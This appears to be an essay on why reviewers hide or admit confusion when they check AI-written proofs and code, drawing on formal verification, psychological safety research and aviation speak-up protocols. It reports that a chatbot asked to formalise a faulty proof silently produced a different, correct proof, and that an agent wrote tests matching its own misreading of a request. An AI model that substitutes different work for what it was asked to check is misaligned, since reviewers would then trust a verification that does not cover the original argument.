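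The referees of the original proof of the Kepler conjecture reported that they were 99% certain it was sound but could not certify it. Henry Cohn, an editor of the journal that later published the formal proof, explains in *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) that the original proof seemed to work, but the referees lacked the time and energy to verify everything.

The referees' report on Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture is close to a confusion report. The referees understood the strategy but didn't know why every computed result was correct, and they said so without calling the proof wrong. Several things probably made it easier for them to be honest. There were twelve of them, so nobody was alone. The proof was also so large that failing to check it all reflected badly on no one, just as the villagers in Odisha found it less embarrassing to be confused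 by a long pamphlet than by a short one. Hales gives another possible reason in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024). The conjecture had a notorious history of false claims, so a referee could be cautious without seeming suspicious of him in particular.

The journal handled the report less well. Its editors planned to print a note warning readers that parts of the proof had been impossible to check. They later dropped the note and issued a general policy on computer-assisted proofs, under which referees might not check the computer part line by line but will examine how the authors guarded against errors. The policy is reasonable, but readers can't learn from it what the referees of this proof left unchecked. They have to read the editors' foreword in *Discrete and Computational Geometry*, which published the proof in full in 2006.

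Hales was frustrated by the delay and started a project to write a formal proof that a computer could check from the axioms up. The project took an estimated twenty years of work in total and about half a million lines of code. The team finished it in 2014.

The referees were right not to certify every step of the proof. While rewriting it so that a computer could check it, Hales and his collaborators found an incomplete argument that needed a substantial new section to repair. In *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2015), the official account of the project, Hales, Adams and colleagues report that they corrected hundreds of small errors and an error in the most technically difficult estimate. None of these problems invalidated the theorem.

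Hales and colleagues acknowledge that the formal proof doesn't verify the original proof that the referees read either, because the team thoroughly reorganised the argument.

### AI as an author with a strong record

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents an AI-generated solution to one of the most famous problems in mathematics. The proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time. OpenAI also published it as a formal proof in Lean.

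After results like this, a referee who gets stuck in an AI-written proof has the same reason to blame themselves as one stuck in a famous mathematician's paper. Yet several prominent mathematicians said openly that they had learned little from this proof, and they blamed the paper. In NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford said it had been "very difficult to really extract any human understanding" from the proof. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who uses AI in his own research, complained that the 166-page paper doesn't explain which parts are important and which are routine, but he thought it could advance the field after serious rewriting. Tristan Buckmaster called it terribly written, though he had been working on a rival solution and admitted that his own rushed paper was not well written either.

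They were in an unusually good position to say that they did not understand the proof. Lean had checked the theorem, so nobody could take them to mean that the proof was wrong. They were eminent, many others also found the paper unreadable, and there was no human author to offend with a basic question. A junior mathematician refereeing an obscure AI-written paper alone has much less protection.

That referee may not have a formal proof to rely on, either. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, discusses 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October, 290 of which came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three of the papers without Lean code because of a sign error. Three is a small number, but a reader confused by a step with a sign error might blame their own slowness.

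Submitters can't always answer a reviewer's questions themselves. The mathematician Oum Sang-il told the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *수학 벤치마크하는 AI, 심각하다*, that more and more papers by non-mathematicians present an AI-generated counterexample to some small problem, although their authors don't understand the content. Such an author is likely to pass a referee's question straight to the AI.

Mathematicians also disagree about how much it matters whether anybody understands a proof. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Tao (2026) published a declaration by 25 Fields medallists, including himself. They argue that solving problems is only a proxy for the real goal, conceptual understanding. In the past, solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new insight, which mathematicians would then explain and simplify over many years. The signatories fear that producing true-or-false answers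 ever faster could damage this process.

In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that what counts as understanding changes. He points out that the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose human proof runs to thousands of pages, was already too much for any one person to fully absorb. He says it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret an AI's proof, and he doesn't think this is necessarily a defect.

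If Nguyen is right, it is unreasonable to expect one reviewer to understand everything. That makes it more important for each reviewer to report which parts they understood. Otherwise, they may all assume that somebody else followed the hard part.

Rahman and colleagues' survey suggests that AI has a lower standing as an author of code. Reviewers may therefore be less inclined to blame themselves when they can't follow an agent's code, although this could change on a project where the agent is usually right.

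### What a proof checker leaves to people

One might object that status and deference don't matter once Lean has checked a proof, because fatigue and an author's fame don't affect Lean's check. On this view, if Lean accepts the proof, the theorem is true, and a referee who couldn't follow the argument can still approve it in good conscience.

Reviewers who use a proof assistant largely do not need to understand the argument of a proof. Commelin's team used Lean as a guide to verify and simplify Scholze's proof without fully understanding it. But anyone who relies on the result still needs to know what the formal theorem states.

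The Xena post gives a formal statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c*, and every *n* ≥ 3, *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ. In Lean, the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed. Somebody who tried to prove it would find the mistake, because a false statement has no proof.

It is worse when the mistake makes a theorem too easy. The lecture notes *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* contain an example based on the fact that every prime greater than 2 is odd. A faulty version might begin like this:

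```lean
theorem odd_of_prime (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : p = 4) : Odd p
```

A theorem in Lean might state that if *p* is prime and *p* equals 4, then *p* is odd. No number meets both conditions, so the theorem is true and Lean will accept a proof of it, but it gives no information about primes. A reviewer can spot the problem in a few seconds by reading the statement, but not by checking only that the proof compiled.

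Real statements can be much harder to read. According to the Xena blog, a proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture rests on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's main library. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which the company Axiom has formally proved, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exotic groups. The best evidence that these definitions are right is that the proof succeeded. This evidence is reasonable, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false, but it isn't conclusive, as the example of the prime equal to 4 shows.

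Hales and his team made their statement easy to check on purpose. The formal Kepler conjecture doesn't mention density or volume. It describes a packing of balls of radius 1 by their centres, which must be at least 2 apart, and says that for every packing there is a constant *c* such that, for every *r* ≥ 1, a sphere of radius *r* contains at most

π*r*³/√18 + *cr*²

centres. Dividing by *r*³ gives the share of the sphere that the balls fill, apart from effects at the edge. This is at most π/√18 + *c*/*r*, which approaches π/√18, or about 74%, as the sphere grows. A mathematician can check this in a few minutes, although the proof took twenty years of work.

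Someone also has to check that the Lean code compiles and states the right theorem. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author told Anthropic that they couldn't make any claims about the work until they had seen it compile, and the company lent them a machine with 96 processor cores. Of OpenAI's 290 papers with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a referee who took the word "Lean" to mean that the main theorem had been formally checked would have been wrong about those papers.

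Even when the main theorem in Lean matches the one in the paper, Lean may have checked a different proof. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave a chatbot a true statement, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1, with a faulty proof. The proof factorises the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which is −1 at *x* = 0, where the original expression is 1. They asked the chatbot to translate this proof into Lean. It instead produced a correct proof using (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and Lean accepted it, which confirmed the statement but not the original proof.

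Bastounis and colleagues also found a less dramatic mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. One lemma in the paper bounds the first *m* derivatives of a function using *m* + 4 derivatives of another, while the closest Lean result needs *m* + 5. The Lean result is weaker, so Lean hasn't verified the lemma as stated in the paper. They don't claim that the lemma is false, and the blow-up theorem is correct either way. But a mathematician who wants to use the lemma elsewhere should check it, and a referee who doesn't follow it should say so.

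Software has a similar problem, with tests in place of the formal statement. Suppose the online shop asks an agent to try a declined card three times. The agent takes this to mean one attempt and then three retries. It writes the payment code accordingly, along with this test:

```python
def test_retry_limit():
    bank = FakeBank(always_declines=True)
    pay(order, bank)
    assert bank.attempts == 4
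```

The test passes because the code and the test are based on the same misreading. The reviewer can catch the mistake by comparing the last line with the original request, even if they don't understand the retry code.

Tests give weaker guarantees than proofs. A theorem proved in Lean holds for every case its statement covers, while a test checks only the case somebody thought to write down. If the fake bank always replies at once, neither running the tests nor reading them carefully will reveal the double charge. To find it, the reviewer has to understand the code well enough to wonder what happens when the bank is slow.

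## Psychological safety in review teams

A reviewer who wonders what happens when the bank is slow still has to ask, and whether they do depends partly on what happened to the last person who asked. If colleagues rolled their eyes, everyone who saw it learned that asking can be embarrassing. *Psychological safety* is a team's shared belief that members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without being punished or humiliated. Because the belief belongs to the team, an engineer who fears looking incompetent may ask freely on one team and never on another.

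### What the scale measures

Most researchers measure psychological safety with a questionnaire that Amy Edmondson of Harvard published in *Psychological Safety and Learning Behavior in Work Teams* (1999). Team members rate seven statements on a seven-point scale from "very inaccurate" to "very accurate". Four of them are:

- "If you make a mistake on this team, it is often held against you."
- "Members of this team are able to bring up problems and tough issues."
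- "It is safe to take a risk on this team."
- "It is difficult to ask other members of this team for help."

Agreeing with the first or last statement lowers the score. None of the seven statements mentions failing to understand something. *Antecedents of Psychological Safety in Agile Software Development Teams* (Alami, Zahedi and Krancher, 2023) comes closest, because its version of the statement about risk gives disclosing one's own knowledge gaps as an example.

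*Psychological safety*, a review of the evidence by Capezio, Barends and colleagues (2024), distinguishes safety from trust. If you trust your colleagues, you give them the benefit of the doubt, and if you feel safe, you expect them to give it to you. A reviewer may trust an engineer to have tested the agent's payment code and still expect that engineer to sneer at a basic question. This is a bad combination, because the trust is a reason to approve the code and the expected sneer is a reason not to ask about it.

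Politeness can be a sign that people feel unsafe. *Making it safe* (Nembhard and Edmondson, 2006) cites research showing that low-status people take more care to save face when they address high-status people than the other way round. A reviewer who writes "sorry, probably a silly question, but could you possibly explain this?" may be on a less safe team than one who writes "I'm lost here".

Psychological safety is compatible with high standards. Edmondson quotes a hospital nurse who saw the high stakes of her work as a reason to speak up. The nurse said that mistakes on her unit were serious because the drugs were toxic, "so you're never afraid to tell the Nurse Manager".

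### Fifty-one teams at a furniture company

Edmondson tested the idea at a manufacturer of office furniture with about 5,000 employees. She surveyed 427 members of 51 teams, whose work included selling furniture, building chairs and designing new products. They rated their team's psychological safety and its *learning behaviour*, which includes seeking feedback, asking for help and discussing errors. Managers outside each team who used its work also rated how much the team learned and how well it performed.

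Members of the same team largely agreed about how safe it was. About 39% of the variation in safety scores was between teams, compared with 3% for people's motivation to do their jobs well. Safety therefore seems to be a property of teams, and a company-wide average could hide a team where nobody dares to ask questions.

Safer teams reported more learning behaviour, with a correlation of 0.80. That figure is probably too high, because the same people answered both sets of questions at the same time. The questions also overlap. One statement about learning, that people often speak up to test assumptions, is hard to separate from being able to bring up problems. The correlation of 0.60 with the outside managers' ratings of learning is more convincing.

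Safety also correlated with managers' ratings of team performance (0.47). Once Edmondson accounted for learning behaviour, safety no longer predicted performance, as one would expect if safety improves performance by encouraging that behaviour. Members' confidence in their team's ability predicted learning behaviour less well than safety did, so a team of excellent engineers won't necessarily ask many questions.

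Edmondson also interviewed some of the teams. A member of the Stain Team, which finished furniture parts, recalled that when the next people in the process complained about drips, the team used to look for faults in those people's work. Now the team thanked them and fixed the drips. When members were unsure about a part, they showed it to colleagues outside the team and asked if there was a problem, without saying what worried them. Similarly, a code reviewer confused by a function could ask a second reviewer to explain the change without mentioning which function was confusing. On the Publications Team, which scored low on learning, a member said that the leader "doesn't want to know if things aren't going well".

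Edmondson expected learning behaviour to matter less on a machine-paced assembly line than in work with uncertain criteria for success, such as designing a product. Reviewing an agent's code is usually closer to designing a product, although a team that merges hundreds of routine version updates may gain little from discussing each one.

### Why a better team may report more problems

In an earlier study of eight hospital units, Edmondson found higher rates of detected drug errors where staff rated their nurse manager and unit more highly, according to Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, a summary of her 1996 paper. She had expected fewer errors in units with better leadership and relationships. She reasoned that the number of detected errors depends on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them.

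The units differed in how they treated mistakes. In the punitive ones, nurse managers tended to wear business suits, and one nurse who had made an error felt "like a two-year-old who had been bad", according to Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* (2001). In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes with staff.

Eight units are too few to rule out other explanations. The best-liked managers may have run units with more complicated patients, for instance. But if willingness to report varies this much, treating a count of reports as a count of errors is a mistake.

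Confusion reports have the same problem. In the team from the earlier examples, reviewers don't understand 400 of 1,000 changes and notice their confusion about half of those. If they report a fifth of the confusion they notice, the team gets 40 reports. Suppose the team's leader starts thanking people for these reports, and reviewers now report three fifths. The team gets 120 reports, although its reviewers understand as much as before. The share of approved changes with a flaw falls from 2.6% to 2.3%. A manager who saw only that reports had tripled might tell reviewers to bring the number down, and they would probably do so by reporting less of their confusion.

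More reports can also be a bad sign. If the agents' changes became harder and reviewers failed to understand 600 of them, reports would increase even if reviewers were no more willing to admit confusion than before.

| | Confusion reports | Share of approved changes that the reviewer did not understand |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 40 | 38% |
| Reviewers become more open | 120 | 33% |
| The agents' work gets harder | 60 | 58% |

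The team's records don't show the last column, but the private check described earlier, in which reviewers explain changes they approved, would give an estimate of it. A rise in reports is good news if more reviewers can also explain what they approved.

### Rank and the leader's invitation

Nembhard and Edmondson studied how rank affects psychological safety in 23 intensive care units for newborn babies in the United States and Canada. The 1,440 staff who answered their survey included 100 physicians, 998 nurses and 131 respiratory therapists. One survey statement, that people in the unit "are comfortable checking with each other if they have questions", fits code review well.

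Physicians felt safer than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but being a physician accounted for only about 2% of the variation in individual scores. The gap varied between units, and in some the professions felt about equally safe.

Part of the difference between units came from what Nembhard and Edmondson call *leader inclusiveness*, meaning words and deeds that invite and appreciate other people's contributions. They had only the non-physicians rate the physicians in charge, because leaders may overestimate their own inclusiveness. Where the leaders scored well, the gap in psychological safety between physicians and everyone else was smaller (p = 0.02). Inclusiveness accounted for 55% of the variation in average safety between units.

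That 55% is probably inflated, because nurses and therapists also supplied most of the safety scores, and people who like their unit may rate everything about it highly. Only 46% of the staff contacted replied, and they may not have been typical. Staff in safer units were also more engaged in improving care, while the number of staff per bed, a rough measure of workload, didn't clearly predict engagement (p = 0.09). With only 23 units, this is weak evidence that being busy matters less than feeling unsafe.

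Nembhard and Edmondson argue that leaders have to both invite contributions and appreciate them. People assume the old habits still apply unless they are clearly invited to contribute, and they stop responding to invitations if their contributions aren't appreciated. "Any questions?" at the end of a walkthrough is a fairly weak invitation. A senior engineer could instead ask which part of the payment code was hardest to follow and treat the answer as useful information about the code.

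Rank may work differently in software. Unlike nurses, who rarely become physicians, junior engineers can become senior engineers, and the people who hear their questions may have a say in their promotion. That could make asking questions riskier for them than for nurses.

### Evidence from software teams

*Psychological Safety in Software Workplaces* (Santana, Monte and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 28 studies, 15 of which used Edmondson's scale. Researchers linked psychological safety to better team performance, software quality and job satisfaction. In one of the studies, people who felt safe tended to take their questions to teammates, while those who didn't preferred outside sources. An AI model is now the most convenient outside source, so people who feel unsafe on a team may ask it their questions in private chats instead of asking their teammates.

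In most of the quantitative studies, the same people rated both psychological safety and its supposed effects in a single questionnaire. Santana and colleagues found no study that took the two measures from different people, and none that followed teams over time.

Alami and colleagues studied what creates psychological safety in agile teams, which build software in short cycles and adjust their plans as they go. They interviewed 18 practitioners, 17 of whom already considered their team very safe, and then tested the resulting ideas in a survey of 365 people. Safety was higher where members were open, the team avoided blame and made decisions together, and leaders took responsibility for making it safe to speak.

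Slack time, team autonomy, and technical practices that provide a safety net did not predict psychological safety. An earlier study did find an effect of autonomy, so that question is still open. The result for technical safety nets makes sense, because good tests reduce the risk of merging code you don't understand without making it easier to admit your confusion to colleagues.

In *Safe to Stay*, Sesari, Sarro and Rastogi (2025) tried to infer psychological safety from what people do instead of asking them. They analysed 60,684 pull requests from 26 popular open-source projects in a 2019 dataset. They gave each pull request up to ten points for signs of safety, such as comments from the contributor or a reviewer, or a mention of another user. They then averaged these scores for each project and examined whether its contributors stayed active.

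For each additional point in a project's score, the odds that a contributor stayed active in the short term were 2.8 times as high, and the odds that they were still active by late 2024 were 1.38 times as high. But a pull request earned points only if its contributor had stayed active, and one of the ten points went to every such pull request, merged or not. A project that kept its contributors would therefore have scored higher even if its reviews were no friendlier, so the short-term result was close to inevitable. When Sesari and colleagues accounted for whether each person had stayed in the short term, the long-term odds ratio fell to 1.05, a very small effect.

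Their measure also counts comments regardless of tone, so a long, hostile argument could look safe. It concerns whether people who submit code keep contributing, while silent approval depends on whether reviewers speak up.

None of these researchers measured whether reviewers admit confusion about AI work. Santana and colleagues searched for papers in June 2024, and the pull requests in *Safe to Stay* are older still, so this research mostly predates the large-scale use of coding agents. Even when an agent wrote the change, the engineer who prompted the agent or anyone else who reads the comment can humiliate a reviewer who admits confusion. A team that already uses Edmondson's scale could add a statement such as "If I say that I don't understand an agent's change, people here think less of me" and compare the answers with how often its reviewers report confusion.

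### Whether raising safety would make reviewers speak

People may ask more questions because they feel safe, but Edmondson suggests that each question that goes unpunished also makes the next one feel safer. A good manager or an easy project might make people both feel safer and ask more questions. Her survey took place at one point in time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Later research isn't much stronger. Capezio and colleagues assessed 89 studies from many kinds of workplace and judged their overall quality to be rather low. They found that psychological safety correlated strongly with information-sharing and learning, but most of the studies were one-off surveys.

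The best way to test the effect of psychological safety would be to raise it in some teams and not others, but few researchers have tried. Capezio and colleagues found no study that measured the effect size of a programme designed to increase psychological safety. They also cite a 2020 review of healthcare programmes that used simulations, videos, case studies and workshops. Some seemed to help, but the results were inconsistent, mostly because the studies lacked objective outcome measures.

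Nembhard and Edmondson describe a more encouraging case. Nurse and physician leaders in intensive care received 23.5 hours of communication training, and afterwards their staff thought better of the leadership and of communication between the professions. In software, Santana and colleagues found only one intervention study. Its activities got teams to discuss normally unspoken topics and improved members' perceptions of psychological safety. Like the trial of a workshop for code review anxiety, these studies measured what people felt or perceived, which may not match what they say in a review.

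There is better evidence that leaders may be able to raise psychological safety by setting *mastery goals*, which direct people towards learning to solve a problem instead of how others will judge their performance. Capezio and colleagues list an experiment in which these goals raised safety by 0.78 standard deviations, a fairly large effect, and they gave the study a grade that covers randomised trials. A review team could try this by asking reviewers to find out how a change works and list what they couldn't work out, instead of setting a target for approvals per day.

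A trial should assign whole teams to each condition, because teammates influence each other. This means it will need many teams. If safety scores cluster within teams as strongly as they did at the furniture company, 427 people in 51 teams give only about as much information as 110 unrelated people. The trial will also need a control group, since safety seems to change as teams age. One study in the review by Capezio and colleagues found that safety was higher in new and long-standing teams than in those in between.

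### When a comfortable team approves too easily

A team where nobody fears mistakes might approve more bad code. Its reviewers could feel comfortable saying that they don't understand a change, but they could also approve it anyway because they know nobody will be angry if it fails.

Edmondson partly anticipates this objection by distinguishing safety from cohesion. Members of a close-knit team may avoid disagreement to protect their friendship, and she doesn't count that comfort as safety. But the distinction doesn't fully answer the objection, because a team could be safe by her definition and still not care much whether anyone understands the code.

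Suppose a confused reviewer rates the embarrassment of asking at 5, the time it takes at 2, and the trouble they expect from a bad approval at 6. The drawbacks of asking add up to 7, which is more than 6, so they approve silently. Then the team becomes more relaxed about everything, and the embarrassment falls to 1 but the expected trouble falls to 2. The drawbacks of asking now add up to 3, which is still more than the expected trouble, so the reviewer still approves silently. If the expected trouble had stayed at 6, they would have asked.

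The usual reply is that psychological safety has to come with accountability. This matters in AI review because LeadDev's survey suggests that many reviewers may already expect little trouble if they approve bad work.

The team should hold reviewers accountable for what they claimed rather than for every approval that goes wrong, because punishing all of those would make people hide their mistakes. A reviewer who reports that they couldn't follow the retry code has done their job, but one who approves it should expect somebody to ask how it works. Some will answer badly because they sincerely thought they understood, so the team should first find out what misled them.

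*The Role of Psychological Safety* (2019) describes how Morath, a hospital leader, combined psychological safety with high standards. She encouraged staff to blame lapses on the system's complexity rather than on incompetence, so that they would feel able to report them. She also pressed for 100 percent patient safety, which reminded them why reporting mattered.

*LIVES 2017 psychological safety vital to patient care*, an account of a talk by Edmondson, describes emergency care clinicians who began working in small groups, or "pods", that shared responsibility for a set of patients. The time to treat a patient and move them on fell from 7.9 to 4.2 hours, with no loss of clinical quality. Edmondson credits shared accountability combined with psychological safety, but the clinicians also worked with fewer and more familiar people, which could have sped things up by itself. The figures also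 don't show whether anyone admitted to being confused.

A software team could do something similar by making three engineers jointly responsible for the payment code. They would review every change and handle any failures, so a reviewer who approved code they couldn't follow might have to repair it at three in the morning.

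## Speak-up protocols from aviation and medicine

A reviewer on a team where it is safe to ask questions may still not know how long to struggle with the payment code before asking, how to phrase the question, or what to do if nobody answers. A *speak-up protocol* is an agreed procedure for raising a concern that settles these matters in advance. A complete protocol sets the words to use, the point at which someone must use them, the reply the listener owes, and a default action if no reply comes. Pilots and hospital staff already use such protocols. A plane crash near New York shows what can go wrong when a crew has to improvise.

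### Avianca Flight 52

On the evening of 25 January 1990, an Avianca Boeing 707 from Colombia ran out of fuel on its way to New York's Kennedy Airport and crashed on Long Island, killing 73 of the 158 people aboard. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Avianca, the Airline of Columbia, Boeing 707-321B, HK 2016, Fuel Exhaustion* (1991), includes transcripts of the cockpit conversation and the radio calls.

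Bad weather had backed up traffic, and controllers had the plane circle in three places for a total of an hour and 17 minutes. At 20:44, during the third wait, a controller told the crew to expect another 20 minutes. The first officer, who made all the radio calls, answered, "I think we need priority." The controller asked how long they could wait and what their alternate airport was. The first officer said they could wait about five minutes, and that their alternate had been Boston but they no longer had enough fuel to reach it.

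A second controller was listening but missed the end of that answer because he was starting a phone call to arrange the plane's approach. He told the next control room only that the plane could wait five more minutes. The controllers there treated it as an ordinary arrival, and at one point had it fly a full circle to space out the traffic.

The crew thought they were getting special treatment. At 21:09 the flight engineer said in Spanish, "They already know that we are in bad condition," and a few seconds later, "they are giving us priority."

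At 21:23 the captain abandoned the first attempt to land after flying too low in strong, shifting winds. He told the first officer, "tell them we are in emergency". The first officer told the controller that they would try again and were running out of fuel. When the captain asked whether he had passed on the message, the first officer said he had. The next controller proposed to take the plane 15 miles out before turning it back, and asked if that was fine with them and their fuel. The first officer replied, "I guess so thank you very much". The engines began to fail six minutes later.

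The crew never used the word "emergency" on the radio. Controllers told the investigators that they would respond immediately to "mayday", "pan, pan, pan" or "emergency", but that "priority" didn't require any specific response. The first officer may have had good reason to think it did. Boeing's bulletins advised crews with very little fuel to request "priority handling", and an Avianca captain testified that the airline's instructors had left Boeing's training believing that "priority" and "emergency" meant the same to controllers.

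The crew also had no set point at which to speak up. The airline's only written procedure for low fuel applied once a main tank held 1,000 pounds or less, and it didn't specify how much fuel a plane should have when it starts its approach. The NTSB wanted regulators to set fuel levels at which a crew must notify controllers or request emergency handling. It also wanted an international glossary that might, for example, define "emergency low fuel" as twenty minutes until the tanks are dry.

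Nobody checked what the listener had understood, either. The captain asked whether the first officer had told the controllers, but not what words he had used. The NTSB thought the captain's English was probably too limited for him to follow the radio. The controllers didn't ask what the crew meant by "priority". The NTSB judged that they had acted properly on what they heard, but thought a question might have cleared up the confusion.

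The word "emergency" at 21:24 might not have saved the plane, because so little fuel was left. It could have made much more difference at 20:46, 47 minutes before the crash. The crew had also planned their fuel badly, which the NTSB named as part of the probable cause. Investigators considered whether pilots in general avoid declaring an emergency because they fear a penalty or paperwork. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) officials said that a pilot who declares one may face questions and must write a report, but needn't fear unwarranted action. There is no evidence that this fear influenced the Avianca crew.

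A pull request comment such as "this delay is a bit surprising" could easily be misunderstood in the same way. The engineer who wrote it may think they have asked the author to hold the merge, while the author reads it as a passing remark that needs no answer.

### Crew resource management

The captain, first officer and flight engineer had never flown together as a crew before that day. The NTSB criticised how they worked together even in their own language, because the captain didn't use the help available to him and the other two didn't actively support him. It thought they would have done significantly better with *crew resource management* training (then usually called "cockpit resource management"), which teaches crews to communicate, work as a team and use every available resource. Airlines had adopted this training because twenty years of investigations had traced most accidents more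 to poor leadership and teamwork than to poor flying skills. Crews can practise in a simulator, where the instructor lets their mistakes play out.

Some of the research behind this training concerns how junior pilots phrase a warning. In the late 1990s, Ute Fischer and Judith Orasanu described in-flight situations to captains and first officers and asked what they would say to the other pilot. Captains tended to give commands, such as "turn right". First officers tended to suggest or hint, for example by remarking that the weather ahead looked bad. A busy captain can easily mistake a hint for small talk. When Fischer and Orasanu asked pilots which wordings would work best, both ranks preferred statements of what the crew had to do together, such as "we need to turn right", to commands or hints.

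The Avianca first officer's "I think we need priority" also sounds softened, but he was speaking to controllers in a foreign language, and he didn't say "emergency" even when the captain later told him to. So his case is weak evidence about deference. It is better evidence that people need words whose meaning doesn't depend on tone or fluency, particularly when they haven't worked together before, as is true of many reviewers of open-source code.

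It is less clear whether the training prevents accidents. Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed evaluations of it in 2001 and 2006. They found that crews generally liked the training and that many learned from it and behaved differently afterwards, but they couldn't establish that it had made flying safer. Accidents are too rare for a trial to settle the question quickly. If one flight in a million ended in a fatal accident and the training halved that rate, a trial would need roughly 45 million flights by trained crews, and as many by untrained ones, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing accident rates before and after airlines introduced the training doesn't help much, because aircraft and their warning systems improved as well.

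Flaws in code are far more common than plane crashes, so it should be much easier to test whether a code review protocol works.

### Challenging twice

The *two-challenge rule* covers what to do when a colleague ignores a warning. In *Video Transcript: The Two Challenge Rule*, Guttman, an anaesthesiologist, traces it to an army aviation manual. A crew member who sees another do something unsafe calls it out, and does so again if there is no response. If there is still no response, they may take over that person's critical duties to keep the aircraft safe. Taking over is the default when no one responds, so the rule still works if a pilot has fainted.

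The medical version also covers cases where a colleague responds unconvincingly. In *Tool: Two-Challenge Rule*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) asks staff to voice a concern at least twice. If the outcome is still not acceptable, they go to a supervisor, and further up the chain of command if necessary. The person they challenge has to acknowledge the concern, and anyone who discovers an essential safety breach may "stop the line", which halts the work until the team resolves the breach.

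In AHRQ's example, a care-home resident has just had a tooth out and needs soft food. Her aide sees a colleague serving her a regular meal and objects. He replies that the menu card says "regular diet". She objects again, and this time explains that the resident has just come back from the dentist and that the nurse ordered soft food. He takes the tray to his supervisor. The second challenge probably worked because it gave him a reason to doubt the card. A reviewer whose first question gets a poor answer should add a detail when asking again, such as the case they still can't explain.

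AHRQ describes the rule as a way to challenge a plan that is "unclear or of concern", so people who are only confused may be able to use it. But AHRQ also recommends keeping the rule for situations with a high risk of harm. Reviewers who don't understand hundreds of changes can't escalate all of them to a manager, who would soon stop reading the messages.

### Concerned, uncomfortable, safety issue

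Hospitals deal with this partly by using set phrases for increasing levels of concern. With the CUS technique, a nurse first says "I am concerned", then "I am uncomfortable", and finally "this is a safety issue". AHRQ's *Tool: CUS* compares such phrases to the words "danger" and "caution" on a sign, which catch people's attention and show how serious the problem is. The technique depends on the listener recognising the phrases, as the American Hospital Association's *CUS* stresses. A surgeon who hasn't learned them may take "I am uncomfortable" as a remark about the nurse's feelings.

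The Society of Hospital Medicine (2025) also lists ARCC, a technique that starts more gently. Staff ask a question, request a change, state a concern, and then go up the chain of command. In "Validate and Verify", another technique on the society's list, people ask themselves, "Does this make sense to me?"

That question comes closest to the reviewer's problem. A reviewer who can't work out why the shop's ledger only flushes on every seventh order has no grounds for calling it a safety issue, but can truthfully answer that it makes no sense to them. However, a reviewer who wrongly believes they understand it will answer that it makes sense.

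### "Say again" and "unable"

Pilots and controllers have standard phrases for ordinary gaps in communication as well as for emergencies. In the table, "over" and "out" come from the FAA (2026) glossary, "unable" comes from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *Training and Safety Tip*, and the rest come from the US Navy's *T-34C Instrument Navigation Workbook*. The last column lists suggested equivalents for code review.

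| Phrase | Meaning on the radio | A reviewer's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Say again | Repeat all or part of your last message | "Explain lines 40 to 58 another way" |
| Read back | Repeat my message to me | "Tell me what you think I'm asking" |
| Roger | I have received all of your last message | "I have read this" |
| Unable | I can't comply with that instruction or request | "I can't approve this" |
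| Over | I have finished and expect a response | "Please answer before merging" |
| Out | The conversation is over and I expect no response | "No reply needed" |

"Roger" means only that the message arrived, and the Navy's workbook warns pilots not to use it to answer a yes-or-no question. Code review has no such convention, so "LGTM" may mean that the reviewer read the change, understood it, agrees with it, or just wants to clear it from their queue.

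A read-back goes further, because the speaker can compare it with what they meant. If the Avianca captain had asked the first officer to repeat his message in Spanish, he would have learned that it didn't include the word "emergency". But a pilot can read back a heading perfectly without knowing the reason for it, so a reviewer who repeats an explanation word for word hasn't shown that they understood it. To show that, they need to put it in their own words or apply it to a new case.

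"Say again" causes a pilot little embarrassment because there are many innocent reasons to need it, such as static or two people talking at once. In the economists' model, able pilots presumably say it about as often as weak ones, so it reveals little about ability. "I don't understand this function" has fewer innocent explanations, but a fixed rule can add one. If every reviewer has to ask after being stuck for fifteen minutes, a reviewer who asks is partly just following the rule, although colleagues still learn that the reviewer got stuck.

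Having a standard word doesn't fully remove the reluctance to speak up. According to AOPA's article, a surprising number of pilots fail to say "unable", even though it is in the glossary and student pilots should know it by heart.

### Trials of speak-up training

Researchers can test these techniques more easily in medicine than in aviation, because they can stage a mistake in a simulated operating room and record who objects. In 2009, Pian-Smith and colleagues used simulation to teach trainee anaesthesiologists the two-challenge rule, and the trainees spoke up better afterwards. But *A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* (O'Donovan and McAuliffe, 2020) reports that the researchers had told participants they would have opportunities to practise speaking up, and that scores were still lower than expected. People who expect a test of speaking up will probably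 look harder for something to object to than they would on an ordinary day.

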